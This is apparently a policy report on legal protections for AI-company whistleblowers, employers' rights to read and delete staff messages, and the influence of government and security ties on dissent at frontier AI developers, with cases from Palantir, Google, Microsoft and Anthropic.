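The original bill has stalled in committee. Sen. Chuck Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups urging the chair of the Senate's health and labour committee to support it, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but LegisLetter listed no action after the bill was referred to that committee in May 2025. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate but can be stopped by any single senator. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing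 energy costs* explains the procedure in a report about another bill. Grassley's attempt failed, and it is unclear who objected or why. The bill was still pending in November.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The annual defence bill is probably their best remaining chance this year, since Congress passes one every year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still arguing about what else to attach to the defence bill, with most attention on exports of AI chips to China.

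### Proposals to override state law

Congress could also reduce the protection that staff already have. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the accompanying bill did not distinguish this from overriding them, according to Roll Call (2026).

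*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) listed an anti-retaliation section in its table of contents. The Future of Privacy Forum says the section would protect employees who lawfully report violations of federal AI law, but would not include SB 53's requirements for notice and an anonymous reporting channel. A safety engineer in California could therefore have lost her right to report a catastrophic danger that broke no law, while a product manager in a state with weak protections would have gained a federal claim.

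Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into 11 bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The rules for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no section on whistleblowers. The act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, with SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 named as targets.

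Retaliation is not one of those areas, so California's ban on it might survive. But the ban protects employees who report that a company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. If federal law displaced those rules, a company could skip a test it had promised without breaking state law, and employees would lose the easiest kind of report to defend. Protection for reporting a breach of the federal rules would depend on other statutes. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal law, so it would probably protect most Californian employees.

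Trahan has since proposed a weaker override. Her new summary, released on 19 November 2026, says the bill would leave in place state laws that protect people more than it does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January, which improves her chances, but President Trump would still have to sign the bill.

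The White House has also opposed state AI laws through an executive order of December 2025, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. But in February 2026, the administration told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

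In remarks to the panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, said companies need one consistent national standard. A similar argument applies to employees, whose protection now depends on where they work. But that argument supports passing a federal law more than it supports overriding state laws, because a federal minimum would give every employee some protection without reducing what employees in New York already have.

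### One untested release under each law

Suppose a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue releases a model without testing whether it can help make biological weapons, even though it had promised this test in its published framework. A safety engineer employed by the company and a self-employed contractor hired to help with the testing each report this to a suitable public authority. The last column instead covers the case where no law or published framework required the test.

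| Law | Engineer | Contractor | If nothing required the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Protected | Probably not | The engineer must reasonably believe there is a catastrophic danger |
| California, section 1102.5 | Protected, because the release breaks SB 53 | Not unless the law treats her as an employee | Neither is protected |
| New York, section 740 | Protected if she first tried to tell the company or an exception applies | The same, if she has no employees | Both can report a substantial and specific danger |
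| Illinois, general Whistleblower Act | Protected | Not if she is genuinely independent | The engineer can report a substantial and specific danger |
| EU, Article 87 and the directive | Protected | Protected | Usually neither, but the AI Act itself requires evaluation of the most capable models |
| Britain, 1998 Act | Protected if the report meets the conditions for that authority | Depends on her working arrangements | A danger to health or safety is enough |
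| SEC rules and Dodd-Frank | Protected if she tells the SEC that the company may have misled investors | The company can't impede her report, but her protection from retaliation is uncertain | Still depends on what investors were told |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, listed companies only | Protected if she reasonably suspects shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Uncertain, though employees of a contracting firm are covered | Still depends on what investors were told |
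| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Would be protected | Probably would be | Both could report a failure to respond to a specific danger |

The contractor is poorly protected in California, where she is most likely to be working. She may have seen the same results as the engineer, and the company can end her contract more easily than it can dismiss an employee. OpenAI's policy covers contractors, but a company policy is harder to enforce than a statute.

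The engineer's legal protection depends partly on what she includes in her report. If she describes only the danger, a court may later ask whether she had reason to expect more than 50 casualties. If she also quotes the promise from the framework that the company broke with the release, she is reporting a violation of state law, and both section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect her. At a listed company, she could also quote any statement to investors that the missing test made misleading. An engineer who posts on Slack just after discovering the problem might not think to include these details, though a lawyer would.

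## Which staff messages may a company read, and which must it keep?

A US employer can usually read anything its staff write on company systems, but it has much less right to open their private accounts and phones. European law sets stricter limits on what employers may read. A US employer can also delete most messages whenever it likes, until it can foresee a lawsuit or an official investigation. An employee who posts a warning on Slack should therefore assume that her employer can read it and may later delete it.

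### Messages on company systems

Two US federal laws cover the reading of staff messages. The Wiretap Act (*Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023) makes it a crime to intercept a message in transit. The Stored Communications Act (*Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*) forbids accessing stored messages without authorisation.

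Both laws have exceptions that employers can use. Interception is generally lawful if one participant consented beforehand, and companies commonly get that consent through a policy that staff accept when they join. The Stored Communications Act exempts access that the messaging provider has authorised.

In *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co* (2003), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit applied both laws to the case of Richard Fraser, an insurance agent. Nationwide had searched its file server for his email because it suspected him of disloyalty, and then ended his contract. The court held that interception has to happen while a message is travelling, so opening a stored email doesn't count. It also held that a company may search email stored on a system it runs.

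Fraser said Nationwide had really dismissed him for reporting it to the state attorney general, who fined the company and sent him a thank-you letter. The court ruled that he still had no claim under Pennsylvania law. Today's whistleblower laws in California or New York might treat such a dismissal differently, but they would not make the search unlawful.

Nationwide ran its own server, but OpenAI's staff write on Slack, an outside service. This probably makes little difference, because Slack can authorise its customers to export messages. California law is stricter than federal law on live interception and generally requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation. A company that scans messages in transit may therefore need consent from an outside evaluator as well as from its own employee. Searching the stored copies later avoids this problem.

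Employees can also lose the confidentiality of legal advice. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Co* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not privileged, because she had sent them through a company account after the company warned that it might inspect messages there. An employee who wants a lawyer's advice before reporting a danger is safer asking for it on her own phone.

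### Private accounts and group chats

An employer that owns a laptop or phone doesn't own the private accounts that staff open on it. Foley & Lardner's *Resist the Urge to Access* explains that many courts apply the Stored Communications Act to the server that holds the account, whoever owns the device. In a 2013 case, an employee returned her company phone while it was still logged in to her Gmail account, and her former supervisor allegedly accessed more than 48,000 of her emails. The court refused to dismiss her claim and rejected the argument that she had authorised the reading, according to Hunton's *Stored Communications Act Can Apply to Reading Personal Emails*.

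The closest case to a private staff chat involved Brian Pietrylo, a restaurant server who had set up an invitation-only MySpace group where colleagues could complain about work "without any outside eyes spying in on us". A manager asked one member for her password. Nobody threatened her, but she handed it over because she thought she would get into trouble if she refused. Managers read the posts, which included sexual remarks and jokes about customers, and fired Pietrylo and another server.

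The US District Court for the District of New Jersey, in *Pietrylo v. Hillstone Restaurant Group* (2008), held that the managers had no authorisation if the member had consented only under duress. It left the question of duress to a jury, which found the employer liable the following year and awarded punitive damages, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The servers' free-speech claim failed. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers, and the judge also thought the posts did not concern a public matter.

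The result changes if a member shares the chat willingly. Winston & Strawn's *Employer Did Not Violate the Stored Communications Act* (2013) describes a hospital worker, Deborah Ehling, whose Facebook friend at work took screenshots of her private posts and gave them to a manager. The court found that the hospital had not violated the Act. A company can legally get a private group chat from any of its members, as long as it doesn't pressure that person.

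### What consent to a phone search means

Signal keeps messages on its users' phones, where the Stored Communications Act may not protect them. In *Garcia v. City of Laredo* (2012), someone took a police dispatcher's phone from her locker and showed its contents to her superiors. A federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover texts and photos stored on the phone. Taking or hacking an employee's phone could still break other laws, so an employer normally has to ask the employee for it.

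Under the California Labor Code's *Section 980* (2023), an employer may not ask an employee to reveal a password for her personal social media accounts, open them in front of the employer, or hand over their contents. The section's definition of "social media" includes text messages and email. The employer may still request material that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, if it uses the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

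Suppose a company suspects an engineer of sending a confidential test result to a friend on Signal. It can probably ask for her messages to that friend, but it has no obvious reason to read her messages to her doctor. It is less clear whether it can ask her to open Signal in front of an investigator. The section bans that request separately, and only the ban on asking for contents mentions the exception for investigations. But under that exception, "nothing in this section" affects an employer's existing rights to request relevant material.

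*Restricted Access to Personal Social Media Account*, guidance from California's chamber of commerce (CalChamber), states that the exception lets employers "require" staff to log in during an investigation, although the statute says only "request". The difference matters in cases like OpenAI's, where investigators asked three researchers to unlock their phones.

The company may not punish the engineer for refusing an unlawful request. If the request was lawful, section 980 doesn't stop the company from dismissing her for refusing. Most Californian employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, and she may feel she has no choice. She could argue, as in Pietrylo's case, that consent under duress isn't consent. But that ruling interpreted different statutes, and a Californian court doesn't have to follow it. She may also have to enforce her rights herself,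 because the California Legislature's *AB 1844* (2012), which created section 980, doesn't require the state's Labor Commissioner to investigate violations.

California's constitution also gives people a privacy right they can enforce against private employers. The law firm Littler notes that a private employer needs no warrant to search an employee's phone, but advises it to consider how strong its suspicion is, how it will search and how much it will examine. Advance notice can reduce the privacy an employee can reasonably expect. In a case about a hidden office camera, Littler reports, California's Supreme Court found that staff could expect privacy because nobody had warned them, but that the intrusion was not offensive enough to make the employer liable. A company that searches one named conversation is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that copies a whole phone.

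### When labour law protects staff who talk together

The National Labor Relations Act protects private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It can protect a Slack thread in which engineers complain about long hours or plan to object to them. One employee's private complaint usually isn't protected unless she is speaking for others or trying to get them to act.

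The Act excludes supervisors, managers who shape company policy, independent contractors and government employees. High pay does not exclude anyone. But a team lead who uses her own judgement to assign work or discipline people may count as a supervisor, so some of the staff best placed to challenge a release have no protection under this law.

Worry about a product's danger usually does not count as a concern about working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled against nursing-home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had done so on behalf of the patients. By that reasoning, engineers who warn that a model could help terrorists are acting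 on behalf of the public rather than themselves.

Staff have a better argument for protection if the danger also affects their work. They could object, for example, that managers give them too little time to test a model and then blame them when something goes wrong. The law would protect that complaint, though a hostile employer might argue that it was not their real concern. As the cases roughly stand, the law oddly protects engineers who object to a short deadline but not those who object to a dangerous release.

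An employer may not spy on protected discussions or give staff the impression that it is, but managers may read what staff post openly. In 2022 the board's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, proposed a stricter approach that would presume intrusive electronic monitoring unlawful if it tended to discourage protected activity. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. A 2019 board decision lets employers ban non-work use of company email, including for organising, if they don't single out union messages and staff have another reasonable way to communicate.

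The board needs three members to decide cases. It had too few for most of 2025, until the Senate confirmed two new members that December. The third member's term ran only until August 2026. An employee has six months to file a charge but may wait much longer for a ruling. If she wins, the board can order reinstatement and back pay, but it can't fine the company.

### The Bărbulescu test in Europe

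European employers can't rely on a signed policy in the same way. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a lawful reason for handling personal data, and regulators rarely accept employees' consent as freely given, because employees may fear for their jobs if they refuse. Employers instead tend to claim a "legitimate interest", such as security, which they must weigh against their employees' rights. They must also tell staff what they collect, collect no more than they need and delete it when they no longer need it. In Germany, an elected works council has a say before a company introduces technology that can monitor staff.

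The leading judgment comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which is not part of the EU and also has jurisdiction over Britain, where Google DeepMind is based. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer in charge of sales, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée. It then fired him, and the Romanian courts upheld the decision.

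In 2017 the court's Grand Chamber ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. It said that national courts should consider six things:

1. whether the employer clearly told the employee, in advance, that it might monitor messages
2. how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results
3. whether it had a good reason, which must be stronger for reading contents than for recording who wrote to whom
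4. whether a less intrusive method would have worked
5. what happened to the employee as a result
6. whether there were adequate safeguards, especially against reading contents without warning

A leak search that starts with a list of who opened a document would be more likely to pass this test than one that reads everyone's direct messages. An employer with a strong suspicion and clear rules could still read messages and pass. An employee who wins may still gain little. Bărbulescu received only his legal costs, because the court considered its finding in his favour sufficient compensation for the distress.

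### Google's deleted chats

No general US law requires a private company to keep its staff's chats. Once the company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, however, it must preserve messages that may be relevant and turn off automatic deletion for the people involved. If it loses messages it should have kept, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume the messages were damaging, require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them.

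Google's internal chat deleted many conversations after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. During several antitrust cases, Google left employees to decide for themselves which chats to save. It changed this in early 2023, after its opponents had complained to the court. Three federal judges criticised the practice:

| Case | What the judge found about the chats | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
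| Epic Games and others, app store (Donato, 2023) | Google had meant to keep the chats out of the litigation | Jurors could assume that the lost chats would have hurt Google. They found for Epic |
| US government, search (Mehta, 2024) | Google went to great lengths to avoid leaving a paper trail | No sanction, because Google lost on other evidence, but a warning about future cases |
| US government, advertising technology (Brinkema, 2025) | Google had systematically disregarded the rules on preserving evidence | No sanction, because Google again lost on other evidence |

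Google had also trained staff to write carefully and avoid terms that might look bad in an antitrust case. Such advice can be sensible, since a careless joke may look like a confession in court. But a researcher who has learned not to write "dangerous" may fail to warn her colleagues clearly.

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's antitrust division rewrote their standard demands for documents to cover workplace chat and disappearing messages. They said this clarified an existing duty, and warned that failing to produce such messages could lead to obstruction charges. That November, the antitrust division told prosecutors to look at a company's rules on disappearing messages when judging its compliance programme.

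The duty also applies to an employee who expects to sue. If she thinks her employer has retaliated against her, she should turn off disappearing messages in any relevant chat, even if she turned them on for ordinary security.

### Palantir's seven-day channel

Palantir is the clearest public example of a company deleting a channel where staff had criticised it, although Palantir is not a frontier developer. It sells data-analysis software to government agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Wired first reported the story in two articles, in January and April 2026.

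On 24 January, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. Palantir employees began to question the company's work with ICE in a company-wide Slack channel for discussing news. "In my opinion ICE are the bad guys," one wrote, according to Futurism's account of Wired's first report. The same employee asked whether a future Democratic administration might cancel Palantir's contracts. Many of the critical posts got dozens of "+1" reactions. Staff had been relying on news stories to learn what their employer did for ICE.

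Palantir's civil liberties team responded by updating an internal wiki page to explain the work. The team wrote that the technology helped to reduce risks, and acknowledged reports of racial profiling. When staff asked whether ICE could use the software for purposes outside its contract, an executive said Palantir did not police every use of its platform and that there would always be "bad apples". The executive also denied that Palantir was behind a database of "domestic terrorists" that an ICE agent had mentioned in a video.

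Shortly afterwards, Palantir began deleting conversations in the #palantir-in-the-news channel once they were seven days old. A member of the cybersecurity team blamed leaks, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a news site that summarised Wired's second report. Employees asked why the company was removing "relevant internal discourse on current events".

The stated reason is plausible. 404 Media's *Leaked* had already used internal Slack messages to report on Palantir's work for ICE, and Wired's January story quoted the channel within days. But a seven-day limit would not have prevented that story, since anyone can take a screenshot on the first day. It mainly limits how much old discussion a later leaker or hacker can copy. It also prevents an employee who joins in March from seeing how many colleagues objected in January. In Granovetter's model, knowing that number might have persuaded her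 to speak. No public evidence shows that managers intended this effect.

Staff criticism continued after the deletion. *Palantir staff reportedly question company's commitment to civil liberties* (Nusca, 2026) reports that after a missile strike on an Iranian school on 28 February, an employee asked on Slack whether Palantir had been involved and whether it was doing anything to prevent a repeat. In April staff complained again when the company posted a summary of a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp. One compared the post to having "taped a 'kick me' sign on our own backs", according to Tangermann, in *Palantir's Employees Are in Crisis*. A spokesperson said Palantir prided itself on "fierce internal dialogue", though staff must sign non-disparagement agreements and may not talk to the press.

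Slack allows approved companies to keep their own copies of deleted messages, but it is unclear whether Palantir did. If it did, management can still read the discussion that staff can no longer see. Otherwise, the company may have a legal problem, because Congress has taken an interest in the same subject.

### Letters from Congress

Earlier in 2026, Democrats in Congress demanded answers about Palantir's work for ICE. *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden was dissatisfied with the company's reply and plans to ask again next year. More than two dozen House Democrats have also asked Palantir and 11 other companies about their contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and any nondisclosure agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Palantir, Clearview AI, and 10 Other DHS Tech Firms Face Questions*.

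Lawmakers who expect to run an investigation often send a preservation letter, which asks the recipient to keep relevant records. On 9 November, Representative Jared Huffman sent such letters to 36 federal agencies and companies, including Oracle and TikTok. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Interior Department Accused of Destroying Records on His Construction Projects* reports that the letters covered business messages on personal phones and asked recipients to suspend any practice that could erase records.

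An individual member of Congress can't start a formal investigation this way. But *'Lawyer Up' And Save Your Texts* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, warns that after a company receives such a letter, even routine deletion could look like an attempt to obstruct Congress, which is a crime. In *Advice for Responding to Minority Preservation Letters*, Cooke, Sokolove and Schenk (2026) advise companies to expect the request to cover new messages as well as old ones, and to record why they kept or deleted messages. If Palantir has received a letter about ICE, it would be risky to keep deleting messages after seven days from a channel where staff discuss ICE. Palantir could fix this by saving a copy with restricted access while still clearing the messages from the channel.

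### Who else can get staff messages

Once a company has kept a message, outsiders may be able to obtain it:

| Who | How | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent in a lawsuit | Discovery, in which each side hands over evidence | The messages must be relevant and the request proportionate. Legal advice is usually exempt |
| Someone suing another company | A subpoena, which is a legal demand for evidence | A court can narrow or cancel it |
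| Regulator or grand jury | A subpoena | The demand must fit the investigation |
| Police | A search warrant for a company's servers, Slack's or a person's phone | A judge must find probable cause of a crime |
| Congressional committee | A subpoena, normally with the majority's support | Enforcing it in court can be slow |

A company can also hand over staff messages voluntarily. In *Walker v. Coffey* (2020), as summarised by Justia, Pennsylvania prosecutors asked Penn State University for an employee's work emails with a subpoena too incomplete to enforce. The university gave them the emails anyway. The appeals court held that it was free to do so, because the Stored Communications Act restricts disclosure only by companies that offer messaging to the public. The prosecutors later dropped the charges against the employee.

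Slack does offer messaging to the public, so the Act restricts what it can disclose without its customer's agreement. The exceptions include warrants and emergencies but not an ordinary subpoena in a private lawsuit. Someone suing an AI company therefore normally has to get Slack messages from the company itself. Signal can provide very little even under a warrant, because it doesn't hold the contents of its users' chats.

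Discovery in a lawsuit can extend to staff messages and private diaries. In a copyright case in November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give authors' lawyers internal messages, including some from Slack, about why it had deleted two datasets of pirated books. OpenAI had argued that the messages were privileged legal discussions. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, the evidence that became public included entries from Greg Brockman's private diary.

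Discovery can help a dissenting researcher who sues over her dismissal, because she can demand the messages in which managers discussed it and the Slack post in which she first raised a missing test. But it may also expose colleagues who wrote candidly in her support and never agreed to become witnesses. Courts can order the parties to keep sensitive material confidential, but the employer's own lawyers could still read it.

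## What risks come with ties to government and security bodies?

Ties to government and security bodies can give officials influence over an AI company that its board and most of its staff never see. They can also make an employee with a security clearance afraid to criticise a contract. But former officials have knowledge that AI companies need, and several have publicly sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon. The clearest public cases, at Microsoft and Anthropic, involved local staff, a business conversation and open threats. Private chats among former officials do not appear in accounts of these cases, so much of what follows about them is inference.

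### People who have worked on both sides

In June 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, to its board. A year later the US Army made Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, a lieutenant colonel in its reserve. The Army gave the same rank to a Meta executive, a Palantir executive and OpenAI's former chief research officer, and asked all four to advise it part-time. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, would lead a new team at OpenAI. Ball said he would work on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance.

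Anthropic's national security advisory council began with 11 members. According to Anthropic (2025), they included a former deputy director of the CIA, a former acting secretary of defense and two former heads of the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons. The council's job is partly to find uses for AI in areas such as intelligence analysis, so its members promote government work as well as advise on it.

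One member, Richard Fontaine, also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to keep the company to its public mission. In 2026 another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who once worked in Barack Obama's White House, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reports that his job will include managing relations with the US government. CSET's *Advisory Board* page lists Joel Meyer, a former Homeland Security official, as the head of Anthropic's work with federal civilian agencies.

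The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that wants to keep people from the AI industry out of senior government jobs, has identified more than 100 former senior Biden officials who joined the industry. It counted 22 at OpenAI, more than at any other AI company. The count doesn't show what these people do or whether they still talk to their old colleagues.

Hiring former officials can also annoy current ones. Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* cites two people who said Anthropic had aggravated Trump officials by hiring several former Biden staff. Moves from AI companies into government can be awkward too. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department dropped the researcher as its choice to lead the federal centre that tests frontier models. The department said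 only that it had decided to move in a different direction, but Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

### Two kinds of former-official chat group

A former-official chat group is an informal group that includes people who used to work for government, military or intelligence bodies. Some contain only a company's own staff. For example, a dozen former NSA analysts at one AI company might share a Signal group. Others also include serving officials, contractors or people at rival companies.

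A researcher who mentions in a staff-only group that her team skipped a safety test keeps that information inside the company. If she posts the same message in a group that includes people from outside the company, she has disclosed confidential information, perhaps without meaning to.

A group can also change from one kind to the other without anyone deciding to change it. If a member leaves for a job at the Pentagon and nobody removes him from the group, the others are writing to an official. People move between AI companies and government often enough to make this a realistic problem.

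It is unclear whether staff at any frontier developer have such a group, but some probably do, since people in most professions keep in touch with former colleagues. Most of these chats are probably about jobs and families.

### How official ties could affect dissent

The most obvious risk of hiring someone from a government agency is divided loyalty, which does harm only if three conditions hold. The agency must want something that the company doesn't. The employee must care about the agency, or fear it, enough to put its wishes first. And the company must depend on her for a decision or for information that it can't check. The first condition often fails. For example, the NSA and OpenAI both want to keep foreign spies away from model weights. The third is the easiest for a company to change, by having someone without the tie check her work.

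Another danger is that officials may make requests that leave no record. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request (Fortune, 2026). Because the request was public, staff who disagreed knew what they were disagreeing with. Suppose an official had instead messaged a former colleague at the company on Signal and asked her to delay a report on the model's weaknesses. If she then proposed the delay as her own idea, nobody could ask whether the official had the authority to request it.

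This works only if the employee has some influence over the decision and neither side keeps the message. It is more likely to work if the official controls something the company wants, such as a contract or a quick review. Opportunities for this are growing because an executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch. According to Fortune (2026), the administration said in August that it had finished the framework for these voluntary reviews but did not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly seen a draft and suggested changes. Five Democratic senators asked for details. An engineer who doesn't know what the framework allows can't easily tell an official request from a personal favour.

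A concern could also reach an agency before it reaches the company's board. If the researcher mentions the skipped test in a group that includes a serving official, the official may tell his superiors, who may call the chief executive. That could help if the company had been ignoring her. But the official would be passing on a brief message without the supporting evidence, and the company might concentrate on finding out who had talked. The law might not protect her either. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report to a federal authority, but a court might not regard a remark to a friend as a report.

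Employees may keep quiet to protect a clearance or a contract. Someone who works on classified projects needs a clearance to do her job, and courts have rarely questioned the government's reasons for revoking one since a Supreme Court decision in 1988. Companies with access to classified information must run an insider-threat programme and report adverse information about cleared staff to the government. Criticising a contract isn't adverse information in itself, but an employee may not want to risk having her criticism treated that way. In Granovetter's terms, she will have a higher threshold for speaking than a colleague with no clearance to lose.

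Secrecy can stop colleagues from checking a claim. A former official might tell a worried team that they would support a military contract if they knew what he knew. He may be right, but he can't show them the evidence, and only someone with access to it could give them a second opinion.

Agreement among several insiders may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an engineer gives a claim about a foreign threat a 50% chance of being true, and any source is right 80% of the time. If three colleagues confirm the claim from independent sources, the chance that it is true rises to 0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%. If all three are repeating the same classified briefing, it rises only to 80%. In a chat group of former officials, she probably couldn't tell whether the sources were independent.

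### What former officials contribute

Some of the knowledge that AI companies need is classified. To stop a model from helping someone build a nuclear weapon, a company has to know which answers would be dangerous, and its own researchers can't look this up. Anthropic worked on this with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which two of Anthropic's advisers used to run. People who know the agency can presumably help the company ask better questions, even though they can't reveal secrets.

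Former officials can also help companies defend against spies. A career counter-intelligence officer might have been less sure than OpenAI's executives that the 2023 hacker was a private individual, and would have known whom to call. Anthropic's council includes Dave Luber, who spent 38 years in public service and was the NSA's director of cybersecurity.

Former officials can also help because they know the lawful ways to report a problem. Many have worked at agencies with an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside the agency. An engineer worried about a classified project may never have heard of inspectors general. In a staff-only chat, a former official could tell her where to report her concern without learning anything secret, which might prevent a leak.

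Past service doesn't show that a person will side with the government. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, former officials used what they had learned in office to argue for the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from former senior national security officials and former leaders of the armed services. Ball, also a former official, joined another brief on Anthropic's side in March 2026, three months before the news that he was going to OpenAI. Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026) reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta urged the full appeals court in October to reconsider the case.

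### Microsoft's two reviews of Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute over Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit comparable to the NSA, is a useful test of these ideas, although it concerns cloud storage more than frontier models. In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store vast numbers of intercepted phone calls made by Palestinians. The unit's commanders aimed to record a million calls an hour. Sources from the unit said some of the calls had been used to help choose targets for strikes in Gaza.

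Microsoft had already looked into its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025 it said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence to date that anyone had used Azure to harm people in Gaza. But that finding apparently relied on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, according to Arab News, citing the Guardian. Executives at the US headquarters later began to doubt those assurances and wondered whether some of the staff had felt more loyal to their country than to the company.

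Leaked documents identified several Israel-based Microsoft employees who managed projects with Unit 8200. All of them had posted online that they had served in the unit or were reservists. Their backgrounds are limited evidence of concealment, because Microsoft would probably have had veterans on these projects anyway. Most Jewish Israelis have to do military service, and many people in Israel's technology industry served in Unit 8200. A company would also have good reasons to assign people who understood the customer.

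Local staff could also have given a wrong answer in good faith. A cloud company doesn't normally look at what its customers store, so an account manager might know how much space the unit used but not what was in it. Secrecy rules might have prevented others from answering fully. According to The Jerusalem Post, Microsoft learned in 2021 that the customer planned to move 70% of its data to the cloud, but it was unclear whether this included the phone calls.

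Microsoft ordered a second review in August 2025, supervised by the law firm Covington & Burling. It examined the company's own business records, including accounts, emails and internal messages. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story. Microsoft had therefore switched off some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't obtain because of its promises to protect customers' privacy.

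The second result suggests that the first review missed something important, but not that anybody lied. The case fits two of the mechanisms above, because Microsoft depended on people with a tie to the customer and secrecy made their answers hard to check. These accounts contain no sign of a secret request or a private chat group.

Microsoft could have reduced the risk without deciding whether its Israeli staff were loyal. If the first review had checked their answers against billing records and asked people outside the account team the decisive questions, the staff's background would have mattered much less. Screening out veterans would have been a worse solution because it would have treated innocent people as suspects. US law also generally bars employers from rejecting people for their national origin or their service in the US armed forces.

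### A remark to Palantir

Governments can also put pressure on an AI company from outside. In the best-known case, an informal conversation between two companies helped turn a contract dispute into a national security matter.

Anthropic had good relations with the Pentagon at first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

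In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Soon afterwards, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior executive at Palantir, which supplied Claude to the Pentagon. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* says they spoke during a regular check-in between the companies. A Pentagon official told Fox News that Anthropic had asked whether the military used Claude in the raid, and that the Palantir executive was alarmed enough to tell the Pentagon.

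Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Pentagon's research, said he worried that Claude might refuse to work during the next operation. He raised this with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and recalled "a whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic called its question routine. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Hegseth the company had raised no such concerns with Palantir.

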